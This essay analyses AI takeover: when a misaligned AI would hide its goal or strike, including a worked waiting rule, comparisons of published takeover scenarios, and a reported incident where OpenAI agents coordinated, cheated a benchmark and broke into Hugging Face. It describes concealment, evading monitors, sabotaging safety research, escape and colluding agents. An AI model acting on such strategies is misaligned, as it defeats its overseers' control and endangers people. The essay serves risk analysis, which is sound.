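An AI that does care about the future may still be too weak to act. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known account of what such an AI would do. While it is weak, it behaves cooperatively, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Developers who had seen each smarter system cause fewer accidents would conclude that smarter systems were safer, so they would trust the AI most just as it became dangerous.

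*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI that has discovered how to tamper with its own reward. If humans found out, they could switch it off, so it would have to wait to start tampering until it had a workable takeover plan.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn in which the AI doesn't wait for its own chance to act. It might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to replace it with a system that had a similar goal. The goal would then have to persist even though the original AI didn't. The AI could even malfunction in a way that gave the programmers false confidence in the next system.

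In another of his examples, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, which it does by giving good answers and earning money. Eventually, it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it can act at once. It needs to conceal the idea only if it is not yet strong enough to carry it out.

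### The danger of waiting

Waiting also carries risks for the AI. In *Can the AI afford to wait?*, Ben Millwood imagines an AI that knows it is in training and has a goal its developers didn't intend. Further training might change that goal. The company might also abandon the model because a better one has appeared or because the board has fired the chief executive. Such an AI might attempt a takeover earlier than it would like, with a lower chance of success. Millwood suspects that the first AI able to make a serious attempt could be worse than humans at many mental tasks and far better at others.

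It is unclear how likely training is to change the AI's goal. If the AI has learned to score well whatever its goal is, training doesn't particularly favor changing or preserving the goal, which might still change as a side effect of other adjustments. A sufficiently capable AI might learn to influence its own training, which researchers call "gradient hacking". Millwood thinks the important question is whether it could do this before it was strong enough to attempt a takeover, because it could then wait with less risk of training changing its goal.

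Some readers questioned whether striking and hiding were the AI's only options. One suggested it could trade with people, seek legal rights or openly argue for its values in writing that might outlast it. Millwood agreed that a takeover looks much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed.

Others disagreed about how rationally the AI would make the choice. One expected that some of the weakest AIs capable of a takeover would attack too early and others would wait too long. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would be fairly rational. The first replied that an AI might reason well about the world but badly about its own future goals, since training might never have tested its ability to reason about those goals. A third commenter expected overconfidence to cause premature attacks, but doubted that AIs would have fixed goals that they were desperate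 to protect.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that would have almost no chance of taking over if they acted early. In its fictional example, an AI called CoCo-Q secretly wants power but knows in March 2028 that it cannot defeat even its own company. It mostly does its work, quietly sabotages some safety research, and never attempts a takeover. A more capable successor arrives in December and eventually takes over. CoCo-Q might have helped the successor, but it could not count on the successor to share its goals or reward it.

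Redwood Research proposes offering such AIs a deal. A company could put money into a foundation that would serve the AI's interests, in return for help making later systems safe. In the discounting formula, this raises B, the value of the alternative. If a deal raised B from a tenth of the value of a takeover to half, the longest takeover worth attempting at a discount rate of 1% a day would fall from 230 days to 69. The AI would have to believe that humans would keep their promise, and if payment came years later, it would also need patience to value the deal.

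### A rule for when to strike

Millwood suggests that an AI would weigh the rate at which its goal decays against the rate at which its chance of success improves. Let q(t) be the chance that a takeover begun at time t would succeed. While the AI waits, it faces a constant hazard h of retraining, replacement or discovery, so it survives until t with probability exp(−ht). Its overall chance of success is

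q(t) × exp(−ht)

Waiting increases this as long as

q′(t) / q(t) > h

where q′(t) is the speed at which q is rising. The AI should therefore wait while its chance of success is growing proportionally faster than the hazard is reducing its chance of survival.

Suppose the chance of success doubles every six months, which is a growth rate of about 11.6% a month. An AI that survives for 12 months on average faces a hazard of 8.3% a month and should wait. If it survives for six months on average, the hazard is 16.7% a month and it should act now. The break-even point is an average survival of about 8.7 months.

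Waiting a full year would quadruple the AI's chance of success if it survived that long. If it survives 12 months on average, it has a 37% chance of lasting the year, so waiting raises its overall chance of success by about half. If it survives six months on average, it has a 14% chance of lasting the year, so waiting lowers its overall chance by nearly half.

If the AI also discounts the future at rate r, the growth rate must exceed h + r. Even if waiting were perfectly safe, an AI that discounts at 1% a day would wait only if its chance of success doubled in less than 69 days.

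A probability cannot keep doubling, so a more realistic curve would level off as success became almost certain. On a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the proportional growth rate is g(1 − q), where g is the growth rate when q is very small. The AI should strike when q reaches 1 − h/g. The table assumes that the AI starts with a 5% chance of success and that g is 11.6% a month.

| Average survival while waiting | Chance of success when it should strike | Length of wait | Chance of surviving the wait |
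|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 28% | 17 months | 24% |
| 5 years | 86% | 41 months | 51% |
| 72 years | 99% | 65 months | 93% |

An AI that expects to survive only a year should strike while its chance of winning is still below 50%. Waiting gives it an overall chance of success of less than 7%, barely above the 5% it started with. MIRI expects an AI to hide until it is nearly certain of victory, but waiting for a 99% chance would be worthwhile only if the AI could survive for 72 years on average.

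Waiting requires much less patience when growth is faster. If the chance initially doubled every week instead of every six months, it would rise from 5% to 99% in 76 days, and an average survival of less than three years would justify waiting that long. How fast the margin grows can therefore affect the required patience more than its final size does.

### What would change the decision?

The rule treats replacement as a total loss, but a successor might share the AI's goal. If replacement were the only hazard and half of all successors shared the goal, the effective hazard would halve. An AI that survives six months on average would then be in the same position as one that survives 12, and should wait.

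It also leaves out anything the AI gains from cooperating. An AI that gets something it values from its ordinary work has more to lose from a failed attack, which favours waiting. If its chance of success is low enough, it might prefer never to attack.

The defenders' strength matters too, because the margin is relative. If their AI systems improve as quickly as the hostile AI, its chance of success will not grow, so it has no reason to wait and should either attack now or give up. If the defenders improve faster, delay makes its position worse.

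Humans might respond to an AI's growing strength by acting first. Goldstein (2025) applies a bargaining model of war to AI and humanity. Both sides can usually do better by dividing what they would fight over, since fighting destroys some of it. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources, a side with an even chance of winning can expect only 40% of them and should prefer any settlement that gives it more.

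But a settlement is hard to sustain if one side is becoming stronger, because the rising side cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. The weakening side may attack while it still can, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An AI that expects such an attack may strike earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that both sides could have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

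A rapidly growing margin can therefore make waiting riskier as well as more rewarding. The added risk depends on humans noticing the threat. If the AI successfully hides its aim, humans may welcome its growing abilities and give it more access, so concealment is especially valuable to an AI that improves quickly.

The AI has to estimate its own chances. An AI that repeatedly reconsiders whether to attack is most likely to attack when it overestimates its strength. If there are many AI systems, the most overconfident one may attack first. If that attack fails, humans will probably become more watchful, and waiting will become more dangerous for the remaining systems.

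### When a large margin removes the wait

An AI needs no patience of this second kind if it already has a large margin when it forms its aim, most likely because humans have given it control of their armed forces or servers. If it is weak when it forms its aim, it must still be patient while it builds up a large margin. The AI in the table that waits 17 months would have to keep its aim for those 17 months, even if it could then take over in two days.

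An AI that was too impatient to hide could still become dangerous. For example, an AI might discount future rewards by 1% a day, value success ten times as highly as its best alternative, and currently have a 5% chance of success. Attacking now would be worth only half as much to it as the alternative. Waiting 17 months for a better chance would also be a poor choice, because the AI would wait at most 230 days, so it would cooperate.

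If a company gave an impatient but previously cooperative AI enough access to take over in two days with near certainty, the AI would have a strong reason to do so. Its earlier cooperation would have been genuine, so inspectors looking for a concealed plan would have found nothing. Developers who relied on its impatience to prevent a takeover would need to reassess the danger each time they gave it more power.

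## Which takeover scenarios require persistence for hours, and which for years?

Several writers have imagined an AI takeover in enough detail to estimate how long the AI would have to keep its goal. In some scenarios everyone dies in the same second, or an AI turns hostile within a day, while others take years. The writers chose how strong the AI was, how fast events moved and which mistakes people made, so the scenarios reflect those choices and are not evidence of what would happen.

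The durations are hard to compare because they start and stop at different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six dates that people can mean when they discuss AI timelines, from the arrival of a particular ability to everyone's death. In a takeover, the goal must persist from its adoption to the point of no return. How hard that is depends on the AI's capability margin at the start, which stage takes longest, who or what carries the goal, and what would happen if the goal lapsed halfway.

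### How fast are the fastest stories?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes the scenario with the most sudden ending. He writes that losing to a sufficiently intelligent machine would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

In his example, an AI with internet access orders custom proteins by email. It then pays or persuades someone to mix them who doesn't know an AI is involved. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machines, eventually including artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and copy themselves. The bacteria drift around the world on high winds, enter people's blood and attack at a preset time.

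The strike takes only a second, but first a company has to make and deliver the proteins, each generation of machines has to build the next, and the bacteria have to multiply and spread. Yudkowsky gives no durations for these steps. Suppose delivery takes two weeks, the machines need three weeks to produce the bacteria, and the bacteria need 40 days to reach everyone. The attack would then take 75 days, plus the time the AI had already spent hiding its aims.

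The AI would need to keep its goal for only the first 35 of the 75 days, because the timer would complete the attack once the bacteria were released. If the AI dropped the goal on day 20, it would have produced only some unusual proteins in a laboratory. If it dropped the goal on day 36, everyone would still die unless it warned people or stopped the bacteria. For a 90% chance of lasting 35 days, the goal would need a half-life of about seven and a half months. A weapon that runs by itself therefore reduces the persistence an AI needs, even if the attack takes just as long.

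AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone at once in something like present society would probably doom itself too. If Yudkowsky's AI had to replace human industry before the strike, the preparation could take much longer than making the bacteria.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also guesses that two years after the leading developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one. He was describing how little time people would have to make AI safe, but the same limit would apply to a hostile AI. Within two years it might face rivals of similar strength, and so could lose even an overwhelming capability margin.

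In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the AI adopts its aim much more abruptly. According to *Clippy²*, a reader's description of the story, the AI, HQU, belongs to a giant company named MoogleBook. International rules require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for the largest training runs, so a researcher keeps HQU's run below the limit.

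Within a single day of training, HQU reads an old text about an AI named Clippy that behaves well at first and later turns against people to make paperclips, and begins to consider that it might be Clippy. It does so because it is very good at playing roles and Clippy's situation matches its own. HQU never becomes sure, but even a tiny chance of being Clippy makes the expected value of acting like Clippy astronomical.

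To see why a tiny chance is enough, suppose HQU thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is Clippy, and that a takeover would be worth a trillion points to Clippy. The expected value is a million points, which might be far more than HQU could earn from its training tasks. But this goal depends on what HQU believes about itself, so it could disappear as quickly as it arose. If another text convinced HQU that it was certainly not Clippy, it would have no reason to continue. A takeover lasting a few days leaves less time for that than one lasting years, so this story fits the thesis unusually well.

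Branwen also gives the AI very little to build. He deliberately used only existing ideas about neural networks, and he mentions that drones sold online already have wireless connections an AI could hack. The reader calls the story a "hard takeoff", which usually means that an AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days or less. Counting the preparation would add little time, because people had already built the drones and networks for their own purposes. The story therefore deserves its reputation for speed more than *AGI Ruin* does.

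### Why Sable needs three years

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell a longer story about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the chronology. A company named Galvanic tests Sable on difficult mathematical problems, running it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer reliably detect thoughts about escape. Sable then realises that it could accomplish more if it were free.

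Sable's capability margin at that moment is very uneven. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, the book estimates that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable has in one night. But Sable has no direct internet access, no money and no machines of its own.

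Sable also has a deadline, because the run ends in the morning and Galvanic will then retrain it. The retraining will reinforce the patterns of thought that came before correct answers, so Sable repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have while it solves a few modest problems. It chooses not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still open when the book appeared, because a proof would attract attention. The next day, Galvanic's engineers unknowingly train the plan into the model.

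Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to business customers. Copies on the customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal Sable's weights, and obtain 2,000 chips to run a central copy that nobody monitors. Sable also breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design just before the public release.

The rest goes slowly. Sable-mini's copies spend two months gathering money and human helpers. Three months after that, Sable treats competing AIs as its main threat and sabotages the companies building them. Soon afterwards, a virus Sable designed escapes from a laboratory and gives people cancer. Six months into the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died. A year later the cancers return and factories start making robots to replace dead workers, and the story follows the decline for another year. These intervals total 35 months, which fits the three years the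 book allows before Sable becomes superintelligent. Sable then develops advanced molecular machines in about a week.

Humans probably lose their chance to recover well before the three years are over. Roughly a year after the test run, a tenth of them have died and every suitable chip in the world is running Sable-mini to design personal cures, so anyone who switched it off would be letting patients die. By the half-life rule, a 90% chance of lasting that year requires a half-life of about six and a half years. The same chance of lasting until Sable no longer needs human industry requires a half-life of nearly 20 years.

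Part of the delay comes from Sable wanting to keep its goal. It tries to improve itself early on, but finds that ordinary training would change what it wants, and it isn't yet clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It has to wait until it fully understands its own workings. An AI that cared less about its exact goal could have become stronger much sooner. In this story, protecting the goal slows the growth of the capability margin, so the goal must last longer.

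On the first night, the persistence of Sable's goal depends on a single system with a humanlike long-term memory. After that, the goal persists in the retrained model, the central copy and Sable-mini. The AI that designs the virus doesn't need a lasting goal of its own, because Sable has altered it to follow orders.

AI in Context changed some of this for its 40-minute video, partly to make Sable more like present AI systems. In the video, Sable has no long-term memory, runs as many copies, and retrains itself directly instead of influencing Galvanic's training. This removes the risk that Galvanic's training would fail to pass on the plan. But the goal now has to survive across thousands of separate minds, which depends more on the retraining having worked.

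If Sable's goal had lapsed after five months, before the virus, Galvanic would have had a stolen model and an embarrassing product release, but humans would still have been in charge. If it had lapsed 18 months after the test, the population would have been sick and dependent on Sable-mini for medicine. People might have regained control once they recovered, if the copies had kept designing cures.

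Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a slow story on purpose. A page on the book's website, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, describes the expansion as "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible scenarios. If Galvanic had told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, the story could have jumped straight from the test to superintelligence. If that jump took only the 16 hours of the test and the molecular engineering still took a week, the takeover would last about eight days, and the goal would need a half-life of about seven weeks.

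The fast version also avoids Sable's difficulty with self-improvement if the AI adopts its aim only after it becomes superintelligent, because until then it has no plan for the improvements to disrupt. The two versions therefore give the same AI a window of eight days or three years, depending on what its developers ask it to do on the first night.

### Scenarios in which the margin grows

Other scenarios begin with AIs that are useful but not yet dangerous. These scenarios include the time companies spend building stronger systems, so they can last much longer than any one AI has to stick to a plan.

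In Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), the two years begin before the AI that takes over exists, so its goal has to last for less than two years. The AI starts as a company's research tool with a modest advantage and becomes far more capable as it works on improving itself. It spreads secretly before using war and engineered disease against humanity. Growth and covert preparation probably take up most of the time its goal has to last.

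*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of most competitors. In early 2026 its AI speeds up research on algorithms by 50%, and by January 2027 a newer model, Agent-2, triples the speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI reaches human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. 80,000 Hours describes the end of the scenario as an AI takeover by 2030.

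An AI that adopted its goal at human level would therefore have to keep it for up to about two and a half years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the goal would need a half-life of about 16 years. If the AI adopted its goal only on becoming superintelligent, the required half-life would be about 13 years. At that point the AI would have a very large advantage over humans but a much smaller one over other AIs, because China steals OpenBrain's model and stays almost level with the United States.

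In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it wanted to. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that nobody knows how well it would do "as weeks roll by". An AI might be able to escape but not persist long enough to achieve anything afterwards.

OpenBrain also updates Agent-2 every day with new training. If it did the same with later models, a goal would have to survive about 900 updates in two and a half years. If each update had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the goal, the goal would have a 40% chance of lasting that long. For a 90% chance, the risk from each update would have to be below about 1 in 8,700. An AI might achieve that if it could influence its own training, but behaving well between updates would not be enough.

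Kokotajlo and colleagues are unsure how quickly the margin would grow. In their scenario, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, or anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A hostile AI waiting to become stronger would survive a ten-week wait much more easily than a five-year one.

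By November 2026, real AI progress appeared to be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) reports Ryan Greenblatt's calculation that AI was already accelerating research as much as it does around March 2027 in the scenario. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence could be early 2028 if nobody slows down.

Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a burst of self-improvement will make AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, an AI that adopted a hostile aim in 2027 might have to keep it for more than a decade, through many replacement models, before it was strong enough to act.

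### Slow failure and fast takeover in Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humans could lose control without an AI first carrying out a grand plan.

In one scenario, people train AIs to improve whatever is easy to measure. For example, an AI might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. As AIs take over more decisions, society gets better at reaching such targets, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. The goals last because companies and governments keep rewarding the AIs for meeting them.

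In the other scenario, training happens to produce AIs that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps them perform well. They behave as long as misbehaviour would get them switched off. Eventually people depend on so many of these systems that they couldn't recover if a large number failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then start a chain of failures. The collapse might be quick, but the systems would have needed years to spread.

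This second kind of failure requires much less of each AI than Sable's plan does. Suppose 1,000 systems seek influence, each system's goal has a half-life of one year, and the systems drift independently. After five years, about 31 of them would still seek influence, and new training might have added others. A single plotter whose goal had the same half-life would have only a 3% chance of keeping it that long.

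By November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers continued at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He gave these estimates in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, where he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, although he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

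Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that a week earlier Christiano had called takeover a high risk within three years. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate for those three years as near 50% if AI companies don't take proactive steps. At a constant rate, that would be about 21% a year.

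A forecast of how soon a takeover could come is different from an estimate of how long it would take, since a slow takeover might already have begun. But Christiano's one-year figures do limit the length of the plan if a takeover needs superintelligence. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year and puts the total risk of takeover above 10%, so a takeover would have to follow within the same year in more than 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrived. If it were equally likely to arrive in any month, an average of six months would remain for the takeover. Christiano therefore seems to think that a superintelligent AI could quite plausibly take over within months.

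Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises Christiano's takeover scenario. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that runs it and copies itself to computers outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. This might all happen within 6 to 12 months. The last step depends on the AI acquiring military force, which Steckler considers unlikely.

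In lectures in Toronto that month, Christiano described how an AI could make it harder for people to respond. He expects it to recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. The AI would have to maintain that confusion only until nobody could stop it, and its human allies could do much of this for it. A political movement that believed it was defending people from government abuse would keep going even if the AI stopped pursuing its goal.

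Christiano also described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in just a few months, which would shorten any wait for strength.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this picture close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016, except for the timing. The slow failures Christiano described in 2019 remain possible if progress is slower than he now fears. They would also make a rapid takeover easier by giving a hostile AI access in advance.

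### Can there be a takeover without a plotter?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of their work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want. For instance, a government that raised nearly all its revenue from automated companies could ignore a strike without losing much revenue.

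Competition would keep this process going. A company that refused to replace its staff would lose business to one that did, and a country that held back might fall behind its neighbours. Companies that grew rich from automation could also spend money to change laws that restricted them. Everyone involved might have good reasons for each step and still dislike the overall result.

The AIs in this scenario only have to do particular jobs better or more cheaply than people; they don't need a margin over everyone who would resist them. They also don't need persistent goals. If an AI that schedules deliveries started to pursue something else, its owner would replace it with another AI rather than with human schedulers. The pressure to automate would have to last for years or decades, even if no AI remembered anything from one day to the next.

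People could still interrupt a gradual process. A treaty or a popular law might remove much of the pressure to automate while humans still had enough political power to enforce it. If the pressure eased for a few years, people could rebuild institutions that depended on human participation. They would therefore have much longer to interrupt a gradual process than a coup, but many competing companies and countries would have to act together.

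This is arguably a different kind of event from a takeover, since the word ordinarily implies that someone takes control. It also makes little sense to ask how long an AI must stick to its plan if it has no plan.

The result would still count as a takeover if AI systems ended up with control that humans could not recover. It resembles Carlsmith's case in which many AIs gain power without coordinating, except that these AIs need not want power. A gradual loss of control can still have a point of no return, as Mowshowitz notes.

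The objection is right in one respect. The thesis is about how long a takeover attempt must be sustained, so a scenario without an attempt cannot confirm or refute it. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does affect what someone might conclude from the thesis, because humans could still lose control permanently even if AIs were too forgetful for a long plot and too weak for a short one.

### Would AIs seize power together?

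Most scenarios that involve a plot assume that the AIs act as one. The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts they will. In an outline for an essay on decisive strategic advantage, he argued that an AI, or a unified set of AIs, was unlikely to seize the world violently. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, about the same as Christiano's figure for a single year.

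Barnett argued partly from statistics. Wealth among people, revenue among businesses and power among countries are all unequal, but a single party rarely holds more than 80% of the total. He expected the same among AIs. Competing companies would train different systems, and even copies of one model might each pursue its own interests. AIs would get better at coordinating, but he thought this would happen gradually enough for people to notice and react.

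He also argued, much as Goldstein's bargaining model implies, that a powerful AI might do better by trading and obeying the law than by fighting. Humans would be so weak that the AI could defeat them easily but would gain little by doing so.

Commenters challenged both parts. One suggested comparing species instead of companies, which makes humans look far more dominant. The same commenter pointed out that even weak humans could threaten an AI by building another AI with different goals. An AI that expected to use most of the sun's energy afterward might also consider the losses from a war trivial.

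Another commenter thought that misaligned AIs might hold only a temporary advantage, because humans could use AI to make rapid progress on alignment and catch up. The AIs might then have to use their advantage quickly. Barnett replied that this assumes the AIs would form a single group against humans, which he disputes.

For a coalition of AIs to take over, its agreement has to persist as well as its members' goals. A swift takeover would give the members less time to fall out, so a temporary alliance might be enough. A three-year plan would give each of them many chances to betray the others in return for a reward from humans. Barnett's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to slow plots by several AIs than to fast ones. It applies less to Sable, because Sable sabotages its competitors before they can become its equals.

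His peaceful alternative might also be less reassuring than it sounds. He expected humans to keep legal rights and possibly much of their wealth, even if they became relatively powerless compared with the AIs. But if they could not change the laws that protected them, they would already have lost control in much the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### The scenarios compared

None of the scenarios clearly takes only hours from when an AI adopts its aim to the point of no return. Some steps take hours or seconds, such as Sable's first night and the final strike in *AGI Ruin*, but they are parts of longer plans. The shortest plans take days, and they depend either on existing equipment or on an AI that becomes superintelligent before it adopts its aim. The plans that take years begin with AIs that still have to gain strength, access or a replacement for human workers.

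In the table, a dagger (†) marks an entry that is an inference from the scenario and does not come from its writer.

| Scenario | Margin at the start | From aim to point of no return | Longest stage | What carries the goal | If the goal lapsed halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen's story | Large, using machines that people have already built† | Days† | Open seizure† | One model's belief that it might be Clippy | Owners could retake their machines† |
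| Sable, fast version | Overwhelming | About eight days† | Building molecular machines† | One superintelligent AI† | Humans might recover if the machines had not spread† |
| *AGI Ruin* | Overwhelming intelligence, little equipment | Weeks or months† | Covert preparation† | The AI, then machines with a timer | The plan would fail before the release but not after it† |
| Christiano's 2026 scenario | Superhuman ability | Months† | Growth inside the company† | A swarm of agents and their copies | Other agents or human allies might continue† |
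| Sable, as published | Very fast thought, no money or access | About a year† | Replacing human workers† | Memory, retraining, a central copy and Sable-mini | Humans would keep control if it lapsed before the virus† |
| Clymer's story | Modest, then large | Less than two years† | Growth and covert preparation† | Copies of one model† | Humans would probably keep control if it lapsed before the war† |
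| *AI 2027* | Large over humans, small over rival AIs† | Up to two and a half years† | Gaining physical power† | A series of retrained models† | A rival AI might take over instead† |
| *What failure looks like* | Small for each system† | Years† | Spread through society | Many separate AIs and the targets that people reward | Other systems would continue† |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Enough to replace human workers | No aim; years or decades† | Spread through institutions | Competition and institutions | Owners would replace one AI with another† |

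## Can many short-lived agents sustain a plan that none of them holds for long?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and began working together to cheat on a test. About 700 of them later broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents stopped within hours and others arrived days later, but the group kept pursuing the same goals. If agents could pass on a takeover plan in this way, the plan might last much longer than any one agent's goal.

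### Passing a goal on or recreating it

Agents can keep a plan going beyond their own runs by leaving written notes, briefing a successor, or dividing the work so that if one agent is lost, the group loses only that agent's share. A plan can also continue because the operator gives many copies the same task. Each new copy then forms the aim on its own, so no other agent has to pass it on.

A goal that agents pass on can change a little at each hand-off, and the changes add up. If each agent runs for two days and then briefs the next, a one-year plan needs about 182 hand-offs. For the goal to have a 90% chance of arriving intact, the chance of losing it at any one hand-off must be below about 1 in 1,700.

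A goal that the operator keeps recreating doesn't wear out in this way, because one agent's drift doesn't affect the next copy's instructions. Suppose a company starts 500 agents a day on the same task, and each independently has a 2% chance of joining a plan. The chance that at least one new agent joins every day for a year is then 98.5%, even though nearly all of the agents ignore the plan. But the company could end recruitment overnight by changing the task. In the earlier formula, recreating the goal removes much of the hazard per decision but leaves the hazard per day.

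The plan and the reason for following it can also come from different places. A new agent might learn from notes what others have already tried but get its reason to care from its own instructions, so it would not need persuading.

### The sequence from 8 to 13 July

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off environment. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the flaw they had to use did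 not give access to the flag.

This accident of the benchmark's design mattered a great deal. OpenAI's technical report found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

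| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents start one message board at about 17:00. At about 23:00 another agent, unaware of it, starts the board that becomes popular. |
| 9 July | Agents confirm a way to work out the flag for any task. The board's founder hands its research to a successor, which assigns work to others. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them. |
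| 11 July | Agents extract files from Hugging Face's servers and later run their own commands there. Hundreds join the attack. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 many agents stop at once, including the attack's main coordinators. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |

The agents wanted a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. They had read about such a check in the benchmark's paper, but OpenAI hadn't used one, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Ajeya Cotra told Patel (2026) that within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent five days trying to hide it.

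A shared mistake therefore kept the plan going. Hundreds of agents read the same paper, drew the same wrong conclusion and repeated it to newcomers. Here the copies drifted together, but their shared error prolonged the effort instead of ending it.

### What did the agents hand over?

The board's founder took the name PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours after it opened the board, a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could use more computing before it had to stop. The founder decided the newcomer could "take over research" and posted notes for its successor. The two agents ran at the same time for a while, so the successor could ask questions as well as read the notes.

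The successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients delegated parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

This hand-off was about as easy as one can be, because both agents had the same impossible task. The founder had to pass on what it knew, but it did not have to give its successor a reason to continue. A hostile AI briefing a newer model that had different instructions and training would have to do both.

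Other projects continued without anyone choosing a successor to lead them. One agent proposed an experiment to find out how the scorer worked, and several others tried it on 9 July before interest faded. Later the founder's successor read their notes, revived the idea and appointed a series of agents to run it. On 11 July one experiment produced a useful result. By then the agent that first suggested it had withdrawn from its own trial, but its idea was still on the board for others to find.

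The attack on Hugging Face passed between agents in a similar way. On 9 July the founder suggested looking for credentials, the next day a second agent found them, and on 11 July a third became an important coordinator. The founder's successor sent some assignments but never led the attack, and it lost interest after learning that Hugging Face's systems probably had no connection to its own task.

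Agents also covered for one another. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. But the agents often coordinated less well. They duplicated work and ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step.

### Rebuilding after a wipe

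Agents had been leaving each other messages in the same store of software packages since May, while OpenAI was training its models. On 6 July, after agents had broken into the store and overloaded it, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy and erased every message. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July. Within about 20 hours agents were leaving messages again, and six hours later the founder independently had the same idea.

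The agents' training connected the old boards to the new ones, even though no notes did. OpenAI reports that the main model was in training while earlier agents were using the boards. Its training sometimes rewarded agents for improvised collaboration. The habit was probably in the model itself, so every copy started with it and erasing the messages could not remove it.

The reverse happened in a later event, when one model used notes to continue a different model's work. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test run found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

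Even small customs could be reinvented or spread by copying. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently reinvented the idea. Other agents wrote to its mailbox, and several copied the idea.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

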